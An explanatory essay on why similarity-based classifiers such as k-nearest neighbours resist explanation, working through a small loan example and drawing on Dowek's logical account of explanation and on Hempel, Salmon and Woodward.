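# Why classifiers that decide by similarity to large datasets are hard to explain

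## How does a classifier decide by comparing a case with past examples?

A classifier takes the description of a case and returns a label, such as "spam" or "not spam", or "will repay" or "will default". People often build one by fitting a formula to past data, which can then be discarded. A similarity-based classifier instead stores past cases with known labels, measures how close a new case is to them, and gives it the most common label among the close ones. The idea dates from the early 1950s and has a good mathematical basis. Each step is easy to follow, but a person who asks why such a classifier gave a particular answer often learns very little. In *Explanation*, a paper on what logic can bring to the ethics of automated decisions, Dowek (2023) writes that each piece of data seems to contain a bit of explanation, but that nobody can put the bits together.

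The best-known classifier of this kind is the k-nearest neighbour classifier (k-NN), which dates back to *Discriminatory Analysis. Nonparametric Discrimination*, a report that the Berkeley statisticians Fix and Hodges (1951) wrote for the US Air Force's School of Aviation Medicine. A training example is a stored case with a known label. Each case consists of features, which are recorded properties such as a borrower's income or the brightness of a pixel. A distance is a number calculated from the features of two cases, and it is small if the cases are alike. To label a new case, the classifier computes its distance to every training example, finds the k closest, and returns the label that most of them have. *k-Nearest Neighbour Classifiers* (Cunningham and Delany, 2007) explains that this is called "lazy" learning because training only stores the examples, and the rest of the computation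 happens when there is a new case to label.

### A loan and six old cases

Suppose a bank has six old loans on file and wants to decide on a seventh. A real bank would have many thousands of loans and more than two features, but six loans are few enough to do the calculations by hand. The features are income and debt, both in thousands of euros. The new applicant has an income of 30 and a debt of 10, written as (30, 10).

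| Stored case | Income | Debt | What happened | Distance from the applicant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | 29 | 11 | defaulted | 1.41 |
| A | 32 | 11 | defaulted | 2.24 |
| C | 31 | 7 | repaid | 3.16 |
| D | 27 | 12 | defaulted | 3.61 |
| E | 34 | 10 | repaid | 4.00 |
| F | 30 | 5 | repaid | 5.00 |

The distances are Euclidean, or straight-line, distances, calculated by squaring the difference in each feature, adding the squares and taking the square root. For B that is √(1² + 1²), or 1.41. With k = 3, the nearest neighbours are B, A and C. Two of them defaulted and one repaid, so the classifier predicts a default by majority vote and the bank refuses the loan.

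*Explaining k-Nearest Neighbors* (Barceló, Kozachinskiy and colleagues, 2026) describes the same calculation as a circle that grows around the applicant and takes in stored cases one by one. The classifier chooses the first label to collect more than half of the k votes. Here the circle takes in B, then A, which decides the result at a radius of 2.24. C affects only the final vote count.

An odd k prevents a drawn vote between two labels, but two stored cases can still lie at exactly the same distance and tie for the last place. The literature settles such ties by more or less arbitrary rules. The textbook by Devroye, Györfi and Lugosi, *A Probabilistic Theory of Pattern Recognition*, counts the case earlier in the file as closer, whereas Barceló and colleagues favour the positive label. Nothing requires k to be 3 either. The bank refuses with k = 1, where only B counts, and with k = 5, where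 the vote is 3 to 2. Some versions give nearer neighbours more weight. In the basic scheme that Cunningham and Delany describe, each vote is worth one divided by the distance, which gives B and A together 1.15 against 0.32 for C.

The choice of distance is more delicate. If a clerk had recorded incomes in hundreds of euros and left the debts in thousands, a difference in income would weigh ten times as much. The three nearest cases would then be F, B and C, and the bank would grant the loan by 2 to 1, although nothing about the seven people had changed. Cunningham and Delany guard against this by first rescaling every numeric feature to run from 0 to 1. (Both features in the table span seven thousand euros, so rescaling would not change the order of the cases.) But giving all features equal ranges is also a decision about how much each one matters, and their general formula has a separate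 weight for each feature, which somebody has to set.

Even with the units fixed, the choice of distance formula can change which case is nearest. Cunningham and Delany compare the distances from the point (1, 1) to (5, 1) and (4, 4). Adding the differences in the coordinates gives distances of 4 and 6. Squaring the differences, adding them and taking the square root gives 4 and 4.24. Using cubes and a cube root instead gives 4 and 3.78, so (4, 4) becomes the nearer point.

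One variant doesn't use k. It computes the new case's average distance to the stored cases with each label and picks the label with the smaller average. In Dowek's example, the stored cases are pictures of cats and dogs, and a new picture most likely shows a dog because it is closer, on average, to the dogs. In the loan file, the average distance is 2.42 to the three defaulters and 4.05 to the three who repaid, so the bank refuses again. Every stored case contributes to these averages, including F, which is at a distance of 5 and had no vote under k-NN with k = 3. With a million stored cases, the calculation would include a million distances.

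Income and debt are already numbers, but pictures and sentences are harder to compare. Shifting a photograph of a dog slightly to the left changes many pixels, even though it still shows the same dog. The usual solution is to measure the distance between embeddings instead of pixels. An embedding is the list of numbers that a trained neural network uses to represent a case. If the network has been trained well, cases that people would call alike have embeddings that are close together. Barceló and colleagues mention an everyday use, retrieval-augmented generation, in which software finds the passages most relevant to a query by a nearest-neighbour search among text embeddings. Embeddings are harder to interpret than data such as income, because the individual numbers in them usually have no name.

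### Why the vote deserves any trust

The statistical reason for counting the defaults of B and A against somebody else starts with the fact that the features do not settle the outcome. Among all people with an income of 30 and a debt of 10, some fraction η (the Greek letter eta) will default, and η varies with income and debt. Somebody who knew η for every income and debt could apply the Bayes rule, which predicts default where η exceeds one half and repayment elsewhere. The rule still errs with probability η or 1 − η, whichever is smaller, but no classifier that uses only these two features errs less often.

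Although η is unknown, Thomas Cover and Peter Hart showed in 1967 that, with unlimited data, a single nearest neighbour errs at most twice as often as the best possible rule, the Bayes rule. The nearest stored case then has almost the same features as the new one, and so practically the same η. Its label is like a second toss of the same biased coin. The classifier errs when the two tosses differ, which happens with probability 2η(1 − η). Since neither η nor 1 − η can exceed 1, this is at most twice the smaller of the two, which is the Bayes rule's error rate. If one in ten borrowers with the same features defaults, the Bayes rule errs on 10% of them, a single nearest neighbour on 18%, and a majority vote of three neighbours on about 12%.

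Cover and Hart had to make an assumption about the distribution of the data to prove their inequality for nearest neighbor classification. Devroye (1981), in *On the Inequality of Cover and Hart in Nearest Neighbor Discrimination*, gave two proofs that need no such assumption, one of them due to Charles Stone.

Stone also removed the factor of two. Let n be the number of stored cases. Stone proved in 1977 that if k grows without limit as n grows, while k/n shrinks to zero, the expected error of k-NN approaches that of the Bayes rule, whatever the distribution. As k grows, chance differences between individual borrowers average out. As k/n shrinks, the voters make up a smaller share of the file, so they lie closer to the new case and their η approaches its own. Setting k near the square root of n satisfies both conditions, giving 100 neighbours for 10,000 cases and 1,000 for a million. According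 to Devroye and colleagues, this was the first proof that a classification rule converges to the best one for every distribution.

The guarantee does not specify how quickly the error approaches its limit. Devroye and colleagues point out that, for a fixed k, the limit does not depend on how smoothly η varies from point to point. That smoothness does affect how fast the error approaches the limit, which matters to a bank because it has a limited number of past cases. Fix and Hodges, who invented the method, soon examined how their procedures perform on small samples in a sequel, *Discriminatory Analysis. Nonparametric Discrimination* (1952).

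Devroye and colleagues find that, with k fixed and unlimited data, the limiting error is the same for a wide variety of distance formulas, a result they call surprising. This happens because the neighbours end up extremely close to the new case under any reasonable formula. The theorem that justifies the rule therefore gives no reason to prefer one measure of similarity over another. With little data, the choice can change the decision, as when a change of units in the file of six turned a refusal into a loan.

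The guarantee does not extend to the average-distance rule either. In a contrived example, suppose income is the only feature, equal numbers of people earn 20 and 40 and always repay, and people who earn 32 always default. An applicant who earns 40 is on average 10 away from those who repaid and 8 away from those who defaulted. The rule therefore predicts a default, although everyone with that income has repaid, and more data of the same kind will not help. A nearest-neighbour rule predicts correctly once the file contains one person who earns 40. The average-distance rule works best when the points with each label form one compact cluster, which they often don't in real data.

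### What many features do to closeness

Classifying by similarity requires stored cases near the new one, and these become harder to find with every added feature. Suppose that each feature runs from 0 to 1 and that the cases are spread evenly. With two features, a box that holds 1% of the cases needs sides of length 0.1, because 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01. With ten features the sides must be 0.63 long, and with a hundred they must be about 0.95 long, so cases in the same box can differ widely on any feature.

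The distances also bunch together, which mathematicians call the concentration of distances. A squared Euclidean distance is a sum with one term per feature. If the terms are independent and of similar size, the sum grows in proportion to the number of features, d, while its random spread grows only in proportion to √d. The spread therefore shrinks relative to the typical squared distance, in proportion to 1/√d. For two random points in the evenly filled box, the standard deviation of the squared distance is 84% of its average with two features and 26% with twenty. It is 4% with 784 features, the number of pixels in the small digit images that Barceló and colleagues use as an example. The nearest case is then not much nearer than an ordinary one, and a little noise can change which case is nearest. Cunningham and Delany show a similar effect for cosine similarity, a measure based on the angle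 between two lists of numbers. It varies less among objects with 20 features than among objects with 5.

Real data are easier for k-NN than the evenly filled box. Adjacent pixels tend to be bright or dark together, so a 784-pixel image has far fewer than 784 independent features, and k-NN can read handwritten digits quite well. Irrelevant features are probably a bigger problem in practice. Cunningham and Delany warn that they can influence the choice of neighbours as much as the features that do predict the label. Suppose the loan file also included the last digit of each person's phone number, and C and E shared the applicant's digit while A's and B's differed from it by four. C and E would then both be among the three nearest, whatever the digits of D and F, and the applicant would get the loan because of a phone number.

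### Explaining the output and explaining the fact

Back to the original table, and to the applicant whom the bank has refused. If this person asks why, the question has two meanings.

Someone asking for an explanation may want to know why the classifier gave the output "default". For k-NN, the complete answer is that under this distance the three closest cases on file were B, A and C, and two of them had defaulted. Anyone with the table and a calculator can check this. Barceló and colleagues describe this as interpretability from a "data perspective", but they doubt it is much use in practice once each case has hundreds or thousands of features, because it is then unclear how much each feature matters.

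Or the question may be about the fact itself: why this applicant is likely to default, supposing that they are, or, in the terms used above, why η is high around (30, 10). Perhaps people who owe a third of their income have no money left for an unexpected expense such as a car repair. Perhaps most borrowers with these figures worked for the same employer, which closed. The table has no information on either possibility, and the misfortunes of B and A would not stop somebody else from paying. Dowek makes the same point about the pictures. The average distances prove that the new picture most likely shows a dog, but they do not explain why it does, as an analysis of the ears or the muzzle would.

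The difference between the two explanations is clearest when the classifier is wrong. If the applicant would have repaid the loan, B, A and C still fully explain the output, but there is no default to explain. (Nobody finds out whether a refused applicant would have repaid, which is one reason the fact in question is usually only a probability.) Conversely, an experienced loan officer may know why people in that position fall behind without knowing how the software reached its answer.

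## Why can a correct calculation from data fail to explain its result?

Dowek's paper also starts from a refused loan. A clerk who turns down a customer ought to say why, and a bank that leaves the decision to a computer needs the computer to give the reason. People can explain decisions to each other without agreeing on what an explanation is, but nobody can program a computer to produce an explanation without first defining one. Dowek looked for this definition in logic. He was a logician, and his doctoral research dealt with algorithms that check mathematical proofs, according to Université Paris-Saclay's *Gilles Dowek* (2024).

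Some proofs show why a statement is true as well as that it is true. One example is the proof that the perpendicular bisectors of the sides of a triangle ABC meet at one point. The perpendicular bisector of AB contains exactly the points that are equally far from A and B, and the same holds for the other two sides. Let M be the point where the bisectors of AB and BC cross. M is equally far from A and B, and equally far from B and C, so it is also equally far from A and C and therefore lies on the third bisector.

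### Four proofs that explain nothing

But Dowek gives four examples of proofs that don't seem to explain anything. One is the proof of the four-colour theorem, that four colours are enough to colour any map so that neighbouring countries differ. In 1976 Kenneth Appel, Wolfgang Haken and John Koch reduced the infinitely many possible maps to 1,482 cases. They then checked by computer that each case is "reducible", which means, roughly, that it cannot occur inside a smallest counterexample. The check settles the question, but 1,482 successes in a row look like a coincidence that itself needs explaining. Similarly, if someone drew 1,482 triangles and found that the bisectors met at a single point in every one, people would still ask why.

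A newer proof of the theorem, Thorup's *The Four Color Theorem with Linearly Many Reducible Configurations* (2026), shows that the number of places where a map can be simplified grows in proportion to the map's size, whereas older proofs guaranteed only one such place. According to Quanta Magazine's *The Four-Color Theorem Gets a Rare New Proof* (2026), this has given mathematicians important new insights into graphs, the networks of points and lines that represent maps. But the proof still works through reducible configurations, and Smithsonian Magazine's *The Four-Color Theorem Has Haunted Mathematicians for Decades* (2026) reports that some experts think a short answer exists.

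Another of the four is a weather forecast, such as a computer's prediction that it will be 19°C in Tokyo tomorrow. Dowek treats the computation as a proof, though only about a fictional world defined by the weather model's equations. Comparing past forecasts with measured temperatures shows how closely that world matches the real one. Each step of the computation seems to contain part of the reason the forecast is 19 and not 18, but there are far too many steps for anybody to put together. Dowek says the same about sorting cats and dogs by average distance, where the reason seems to be spread across too many pieces of data rather than too many steps.

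The remaining example is the product of two numbers picked at random, 7678 × 3706 = 28,454,668. The working proves the result, and it is hard to imagine what else anyone could say about why it is true. Unlike the other three proofs, this one is short enough for a patient child to check every step in a few minutes, so length cannot be what all four have in common.

### A multiplication with a reason behind it

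Dowek sets a different product beside it:

12345679 × 36 = 444444444

Long multiplication proves this one just as well, but here the row of fours clearly needs explaining. Since 36 = 9 × 4 and 12345679 × 9 = 111111111, the product is 111111111 × 4 = 444444444. The same argument works for every digit from 1 to 9. With 7, for example, 12345679 × 63 = 777777777. Lewis Carroll used this as a trick at children's parties. He asked a child for a favourite digit, multiplied it by 9 in his head, and had the child multiply 12345679 by the answer.

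Dowek explains both the row of ones and the missing 8 in 12345679 by turning the multiplication into a division of 111111111 by 9. The first 1 is too small to divide, so it leaves a remainder of 1. Bringing down the next 1 makes 11, which gives the digit 1 and a remainder of 2. The next step makes 21, which gives the digit 2 and a remainder of 3. In general, a remainder of n leads to 10n + 1, which equals 9n + (n + 1), so the next digit is n and the next remainder is n + 1. The pattern breaks only when the remainder reaches 8, because the next step makes 81, which is exactly 9 × 9, so the last digit is 9 instead of 8.

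The pattern also occurs in bases other than ten. In base 4 the corresponding fact is 13 × 3 = 111 (7 × 3 = 21 in ordinary notation), where 13 skips the digit 2. Dowek also works out the case for base 20.

### Proving more than necessary

Dowek therefore defines an explanation of a statement as a proof that first proves something more general, in a generic way, and then applies it to the case in hand. A proof is generic if the same argument covers every case, without checking the cases one at a time. The more general the intermediate statement is, the more explanatory the proof.

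Logicians say that proofs of this shape contain a *cut* on the universal quantifier, which is a step that introduces a "for all" followed immediately by a step that removes it. Let A[x] be a statement about a digit x, for example that 12345679 × 9 × x is a row of nine x's. An argument that proves A[x] assuming only that x is a digit proves it for every digit, which logicians write as ∀x A[x]. Putting 4 for x then gives A[4]. The cut is in one sense a detour, because one could write 4 instead of x from the beginning. The proof would still be correct, but a reader could no longer see that the same argument works for every digit.

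More generally, in a cut, one proves an intermediate claim, or lemma, and then uses it. Gerhard Gentzen showed in the 1930s that every cut can be removed from a proof in standard logic, but removing them can make the proof absurdly long. *Studying proof data with proof theory* (Aryal, 2026) recounts an example from the logician George Boolos's 1984 paper *Don't eliminate cut*. The inference takes a few pages to derive with lemmas, but without them the derivation would not fit in the physical universe. Boolos argued for keeping cuts because they shorten proofs, and Dowek's definition adds explanation as another reason.

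But having cuts doesn't make a proof explanatory. Aryal measured computer-checked proofs in mathlib, a large library of mathematics written by people, and in OpenAI's library of AI-written proofs. Cuts occur in 47% of OpenAI's proofs and 17% of mathlib's. Yet 40% of OpenAI's proofs are longer with their intermediate claims than without them, compared with 13% of mathlib's. Most of the extra length comes from claims that the proof uses exactly once. Aryal's measure of how well a proof avoids repetition counts only identical repeated steps. It excludes the savings from a general lemma used with different values, which is the kind of lemma Dowek has in mind. Measuring those savings on a large scale is still an open problem.

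Even a cut on the universal quantifier can fail to explain a result. For example, we can prove that 7678 × 3706 × n = 28,454,668 × n for every n by doing the multiplication and then multiplying both sides by n. Setting n = 1 gives the original product. This proof has the same form as the proof of the row of fours, so it technically meets the definition of an explanation, but the product is as arbitrary as before. Dowek does not discuss such a case, but he calls the party-trick proof partial as long as the row of ones is unexplained. The division argument that explains the row of ones is a better model because its generality lets one line of algebra replace a separate check of each digit.

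### Rules, lists and bare results

Dowek then uses the definition to sort the examples into three categories. One category contains examples that have a general statement and a generic proof of it, such as the triangle and a loan refused because the bank rejects all applications without a guarantor. In the loan case, the proof is usually just a reference to the bank's rules, which serve as axioms. A rule against customers with a certain eye colour would explain a refusal equally well, so a decision can have a complete explanation and still be indefensible.

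The proof of the four-colour theorem includes a general statement, that all 1,482 maps are reducible, but establishes it by checking the maps one at a time. Often the same fact can be proved either by a general argument or case by case. For example, no whole number has a square of 1,800. Since 42² = 1,764 and 43² = 1,849, and larger numbers have larger squares, every number up to 42 is too small and every number above it is too large. Alternatively, one can rule out the numbers above 42 in the same way and then square all 43 numbers from 0 to 42. This is just as conclusive, but it gives no general reason why the smaller numbers fail. Dowek admits that there is no sharp boundary between the two kinds of proof. A proof with 2 cases can still explain, one with 12 explains less, and one with 1,482 hardly explains at all. He compares this to the word "microscopic", which has no exact limit either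 but clearly applies to quarks and not to whales.

Dowek finds no general statement for the forecast, the random multiplication, or the pictures of cats and dogs, so it is hard even to say what an explanation of them would look like.

### Why an explanation has to be short

Towards the end of the paper, Dowek redefines an explanation as an algorithm together with an input. He draws on a tradition going back to Brouwer, Heyting and Kolmogorov, in which a proof that something holds for all x is an algorithm that takes any x and returns a proof for that x. His everyday example is a book that arrives in the post. The book is proof that somebody has delivered a book, but it does not explain the delivery. The explanation is a bookshop, which turns orders into deliveries, together with the order that a customer placed yesterday.

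*Mathematical Explanations* (2024), which proposes a definition of explanation for mathematical facts, allows that a demonstration such as 4373 = 62² + 23² might count as one. By Dowek's standard, though, this is like the book without the bookshop, because it produces the two squares without giving a general rule that accounts for them. A theorem of Fermat's provides that rule: every prime number that leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 4 is the sum of two squares, and 4373 is such a prime. The two views are closer than they look, because *Mathematical Explanations* treats explanations as better or worse, and someone who only wanted to see the two squares may be satisfied with the demonstration.

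A weather forecast also consists of an algorithm (the weather model) and an input (the sensor readings). Under the new definition it would count as an explanation, which Dowek calls a paradox. To avoid this, he requires that the algorithm be short and run fast, so that a person can follow it. On his view, the shorter and faster the algorithm, the deeper the explanation.

He also suggests a possible cut-off, which is that the program and its input should together be shorter than the statement they explain. This comes from the theory of Kolmogorov complexity, which measures information by the length of the shortest program that produces it. The ranking is more usable for decisions about people, where the cut-off seems too strict. "The applicant will probably default" is five words long, and almost any useful explanation of it is longer.

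### Explanation as unification

Dowek's emphasis on generality resembles Friedman's argument in *Explanation and Scientific Understanding* (1974) that science explains by reducing the number of independent facts that people have to accept without a reason. Friedman's example is the theory that gases consist of moving molecules. If the theory yielded only the law that connects a gas's pressure, volume and temperature, it would merely replace one unexplained fact with another. But the assumption that molecules obey the laws of mechanics also yields the rate at which gases diffuse and the heat needed to warm them, so it accounts for three separate facts. The same laws also cover planets and falling bodies, which further reduces the number of facts left unexplained.

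Joining four laws with "and" produces a single statement that implies all four but explains none of them, which poses a problem for this account. Friedman answers by counting statements according to whether there are separate grounds for accepting them. The joined statement still counts as four, because each part rests on its own evidence. Philip Kitcher objected to the theory in 1976. Roche and Sober, in *Explanation = unification?*, show that a modified version can meet his objection, but they also add a new criticism.

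Kitcher later developed a different version, which counts patterns of argument, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *20th Century Theories of Scientific Explanation*. A pattern is a template with blanks and instructions for filling them. On his account, good explanations derive many conclusions from few patterns, and the patterns must be stringent, meaning they tightly restrict which arguments fit them. One criticism is that Newton's laws can be used to derive the planets' present positions from their future ones as neatly as the reverse, though only the earlier positions seem to explain the later ones. Causal theories of explanation try to solve this problem.

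Dowek looks at one proof at a time, whereas Friedman thinks that understanding depends on everything else people accept. Friedman is also mainly concerned with explaining laws, not single events such as one customer's default. The comparison is still useful for classifiers. A file of a million labelled pictures resembles the laws joined with "and", because each label has its own evidence and is no evidence for the next. With the nearest-neighbour rule, however, the file can be used to label a billion new pictures. If single labels count as facts, this greatly reduces the number of facts that must be accepted independently, so Friedman's arithmetic alone doesn't show what is wrong.

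Kitcher's demand for stringency comes closer to answering this question. The pattern "This case lies nearest to stored cases labelled L, so it is probably an L" works for dogs, loans and tumours because it puts almost no restriction on what fills its blanks, and everything specific to dogs has to come from the stored cases.

Philosophers have not settled any of this. Morris (2020), in *Motivated proofs*, notes that mathematicians and philosophers have very different intuitions about which proofs explain. Räz (2024), in *From Explanations to Interpretability and Back*, writes that no theory of scientific explanation is generally accepted. So an account of a classifier's decision is not a good explanation just because it fits one of these theories.

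### Is the trouble closeness or quantity?

Dowek gives two reasons why the average distances do not explain the conclusion that the picture shows a dog. When he introduces the example, he blames the large amount of data, because each picture contributes only a fragment of the explanation. When he later applies his definition to the example, he blames the lack of a general statement, such as one about ears or muzzles. The two problems often occur together, but one can occur without the other.

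A classifier with k = 1 labels a new picture a dog because the single closest stored picture shows a dog. There is only one example to consider, but we still can't tell from it what role the ears or muzzle played. The classifier did have to compare the new picture with every stored one to find the closest. But the same information would be missing if it stored only two pictures, one of a cat and one of a dog, so the large amount of data is not the cause.

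A file of two loans gives a more surprising result. Keep only borrower B, who had an income of 29 and a debt of 11 and defaulted, and borrower C, who had 31 and 7 and repaid. An applicant with income x and debt y is closer to B when

(x − 29)² + (y − 11)² < (x − 31)² + (y − 7)²

Multiplying out and cancelling leaves x − 2y < 12, so the classifier predicts a default whenever income minus twice the debt is below 12 thousand euros. This statement is general, refers to features, and fits on one line. It also happens to sort all six of the original loans correctly. A comparison of distances can therefore be restated in terms of features if the file is small enough for somebody to do the algebra. With more loans on file, "B is the nearest" stands for one such inequality for every other borrower, so the general statement gets longer with each stored case.

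The algebra helps less with the pictures. For one picture of a cat and one of a dog, it gives a weighted sum of the brightness of every pixel in which they differ. This is a rule about features, but the features are pixels, because the file doesn't record things like ears.

By contrast, a decision can be easy to explain even when the rule behind it came from a great deal of data. Suppose a bank fits a formula to a million old loans, discards the loan records and keeps only the rule that income minus twice the debt must be at least 12. An applicant with an income of 30 and a debt of 10 scores 10, so the bank refuses. The rule and the applicant's figures are enough to explain the refusal, without the million loans. Räz makes the general point that if a model is simple enough, such as a linear formula with few variables, describing it gives a full answer to why it produced a particular output.

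The applicant could then ask why the bank counts debt twice and not two and a half times. The answer is in the million loans, but Räz argues that citing the entire history of an output, including all the training data, does not explain it, because nobody can take in that much. The bank can treat its formula as an axiom when explaining the output, as it does with the guarantor rule. But the formula helps explain why this person is likely to default only if it is at least statistically true of borrowers.

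Dowek accepts that a statistical rule can be an explanation. His example is the rule of thumb that rain in Paris often means rain in Strasbourg the next day, because the prevailing winds blow from the west. If this rule were reliable, it could explain the weather in Strasbourg, but the numerical forecast is more accurate.

An argument can also be too long for readers to follow even when it contains many general statements. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, found with the company's AI model Claude, as millions of lines of computer-checkable code. Landymore (2026), in *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, describes it as almost unreadable, although the organisations behind the proof-checking software had confirmed it within a day. A proof like that presumably contains many general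 lemmas, but there is no version short enough for a person to follow. The random multiplication has the opposite problem, because anyone can follow it but it contains no useful general statement.

### Whatever lies nearest to the dogs

Dowek claims that the cats and dogs example lacks a general statement, but "whatever lies nearer to the dogs is most likely a dog" seems to be one. It applies to every picture, and the classifier gets its answer by applying it to the new one. If "all applications without a guarantor are rejected" explains a refusal, it is hard to see why the statement about dogs should not explain the label.

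The calculation does explain the program's output, since the program works this way for every picture. The dispute is over whether the calculation also explains why the picture shows a dog. Dowek does not answer the objection in the paper, but his other remarks suggest some replies.

He could reply that the statement is general but has no generic proof. If the only evidence for it is success on one test picture after another, it resembles the four-colour theorem, which was proved by checking many cases. This reply is fair for average distances, since that rule can keep failing however much data there is. It is weaker for k-NN, because Stone's theorem covers every distribution in one argument. But the theorem is about error rates with unlimited data, and it would be equally true if the labels were "spam" and "not spam". It gives a reason to trust the label but doesn't explain what makes an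 animal a dog.

Dowek could also reply that the statement is too long to be an explanation. "The dogs" is a short name for perhaps a million pictures, and the statement has no definite content without them. His suggested cut-off does count the input data as part of an explanation's size. This reply works for a large file but fails for a file of two pictures.

Dowek's example of a program that learns to tell crescent moons from full moons in photographs of landscapes gives a better reply. He writes that pointing to the small square containing the moon counts as an explanation because it amounts to a general statement about all images with that square, "whatever the rest of the image is". The statement picks out one part of the picture and lets everything else vary. His other successful examples do something similar. The bisector proof holds for a triangle of any shape, the party trick works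 for any digit, and the guarantor rule applies whatever the applicant's income. The statement that an image is "nearer to the dogs" doesn't let any part of the image vary freely, because the distance depends on every pixel. Finding general statements like Dowek's for a trained classifier is a research field of its own.

This requirement is stricter than the definition of a cut, and it may be too strict. The loan rule x − 2y < 12 uses every feature on file but is still informative, because a person can keep two features in mind and see how one offsets the other. Nobody can do that with the 784 pixels of even a small image. The difficulty there comes from the number of features in each picture, and it would be the same with only two pictures on file.

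## Does resemblance to past cases supply a cause or a reason?

A bank could tell the refused applicant that two of the three most similar borrowers in its records had defaulted. People often accept such statistics as explanations. A patient who wonders why an infection cleared up so fast may be satisfied to hear that penicillin nearly always works. Philosophers of science have argued since the 1960s about when a statistic explains a single event, and their theories differ on what the bank's answer lacks.

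### Did the bank have reason to expect a default?

The philosopher Carl Hempel thought that an explanation shows why people should have expected the event. In his inductive-statistical model, a statistical law and facts about the case together make the event highly probable. If nearly all patients with a streptococcus infection recover quickly on penicillin, and John Jones had the infection and took penicillin, then people should have expected his quick recovery. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, if the probability of quick recovery were below one half, the law could not explain Jones's recovery.

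The bank's answer fits this model if most borrowers whose nearest cases defaulted go on to default too. With three neighbours, that assumption is unreliable. Suppose everybody with roughly the applicant's income and debt has a 30% chance of defaulting, independently of the others. At least two out of three such people will default about 22% of the time, so the bank will sometimes refuse an applicant who would probably have repaid. Using more neighbours makes these mistakes rarer.

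Hempel also required laws to be general. *Axe the X in XAI*, Páez's critique of the field of explainable AI, quotes Hempel's remark that laws are not just "conveniently telescoped summaries of finite sets of data". A report that two of three neighbours defaulted is such a summary. The bank would do better to say that most borrowers with an income near 30 and a debt near 10 default. That statement is general, and B, A and C are evidence for it rather than part of the explanation.

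### Did the resemblance make a difference?

Another philosopher, Wesley Salmon, found examples that meet Hempel's conditions but explain nothing. In *Statistical Explanation* (1971), he points out that nearly everyone who takes vitamin C for a cold recovers within a week, but so does nearly everyone who doesn't. A man who takes his wife's birth control pills will certainly not become pregnant, but the pills have nothing to do with it. In a town where 90% of borrowers default, whatever their income and debt, about 97% of applicants would have at least two defaulters among their three nearest neighbours. The bank could truthfully tell nearly every applicant that most of their nearest neighbours defaulted, but the resemblance would be irrelevant to whether the applicant would default.

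Salmon therefore replaced high probability with statistical relevance. A property S is relevant to an outcome O within a group G if

P(O | G and S) ≠ P(O | G)

which means that knowing S changes the probability of O. In the loan file, half of all the borrowers defaulted, compared with two thirds of the applicant's three nearest neighbours. Closeness passes the test, for whatever a difference like that is worth among six people.

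On this account, a full explanation includes the overall probability, a division of the group into subgroups with different probabilities, and the subgroup the case belongs to. The group has to be divided until no other relevant property could split a subgroup further. Salmon calls such subgroups homogeneous. Patients who take penicillin are not a homogeneous group if some of them have a resistant strain, because the drug doesn't help those patients.

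The choice of neighbours raises the same problem. Salmon considers how to estimate the chance that John Smith will be alive in ten years. The answer depends on whether he is grouped with Americans in general, 42-year-old American men, or 42-year-old American steeplejacks with advanced lung cancer. The philosopher Hans Reichenbach had recommended the narrowest group for which reliable statistics exist, but narrow groups tend to have unreliable statistics. A bank faces this conflict when it sets k, the number of neighbours. A smaller k gives more similar neighbours but a less reliable count. Stone's theorem avoids the conflict only by letting the file grow without limit.

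Salmon's own advice was to choose the broadest homogeneous group. For John Smith that means taking account of age and health, but not eye colour or the number on his car's licence plate. A circle around the applicant doesn't follow this advice, because it narrows every feature in the distance formula at once, relevant or not. In the loan file the circle also mixes B and A, who defaulted, with C, who repaid. The condition that income minus twice the debt is below 12 picks out B, A and D instead. All three defaulted, and everyone outside the group repaid, so Salmon's advice would favour this group over the three nearest cases. (Six loans are far too few to show that it is really homogeneous.)

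In Salmon's theory, an explanation no longer has to make the outcome likely, so the same facts would explain a default if the applicant defaulted and a repayment if the applicant repaid. Salmon accepted this odd consequence. It is easier to accept for radioactive atoms, where there may be nothing further to find out, than for borrowers, whose files leave out job losses and car repairs. Most groups of borrowers are probably what Salmon calls "epistemically homogeneous", meaning that people suspect relevant subgroups exist but don't know how to pick them out.

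### The barometer and the loan file

Statistical relevance is also not enough to identify causes. Suppose insecure work leads people both to run up debts and to default. Or suppose debts push people into insecure work, which then leads them to default. In both cases debt and default are correlated, and the correlation disappears among people whose work is equally insecure. But paying off people's debts would prevent defaults only in the second case. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the general form of this problem, and Salmon himself later gave up trying to define causes by statistics alone.

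In his later theory, the causal mechanical model, explaining an event means tracing the physical processes that led to it. A causal process can carry a mark. If somebody scuffs a baseball, the scuff travels with the ball, whereas a change to the shape of a moving shadow lasts only while somebody keeps making it. No causal process leads from B's missed payments to the applicant's finances, unless B owes the applicant money. But a causal process does lead from B's record in the bank's computer to the bank's decision.

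James Woodward's account makes this difference easier to test. In *Explanation, Invariance, and Intervention* (1997), he argues that an explanation must show what would have happened if things had been different. A falling barometer reading doesn't explain the storm that follows, because a drop in air pressure causes both, and moving the needle would neither start nor stop the storm. To test whether X explains Y, Woodward imagines an intervention, a change to X that can affect Y only through X and is uncorrelated with Y's other causes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Approaches to Scientific Explanation* gives a randomised experiment as a standard example.

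Suppose a clerk changes B's label from "defaulted" to "repaid". The vote was 2 to 1 for default and becomes 2 to 1 for repayment, so the bank grants the loan. Changing A's label instead would have the same effect. The stored cases therefore cause the output. But changing a label doesn't affect how likely the applicant would be to repay the loan if the bank granted it.

B's default can still be good evidence that the applicant will default, just as a low barometer reading is good evidence of a coming storm. Whatever made B default may also be present in the applicant's life.

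Denis and Varenne (2019), in *Interprétabilité et explicabilité pour l'apprentissage machine*, make a related distinction between a causal explanation *by* a model and a causal explanation *of* a model. They argue that machine learning doesn't represent the inputs as causes of the outcome, although statisticians misleadingly call the inputs "explanatory" variables.

The distinction also matters for the applicant's own features. With a debt of 7 instead of 10, the applicant's nearest neighbours would be C, F and B, and the bank would lend. It doesn't follow that a lower debt would make this person more likely to repay. Woodward gives "All the coins in my pocket are dimes" as an example of a generalisation that may be true but doesn't survive intervention, since putting a penny in the pocket wouldn't turn it into a dime. Similarly, people with low debts may usually repay, but that alone doesn't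 show that someone will become a reliable borrower if a relative pays off part of their debt.

### Do these theories apply to a computer program?

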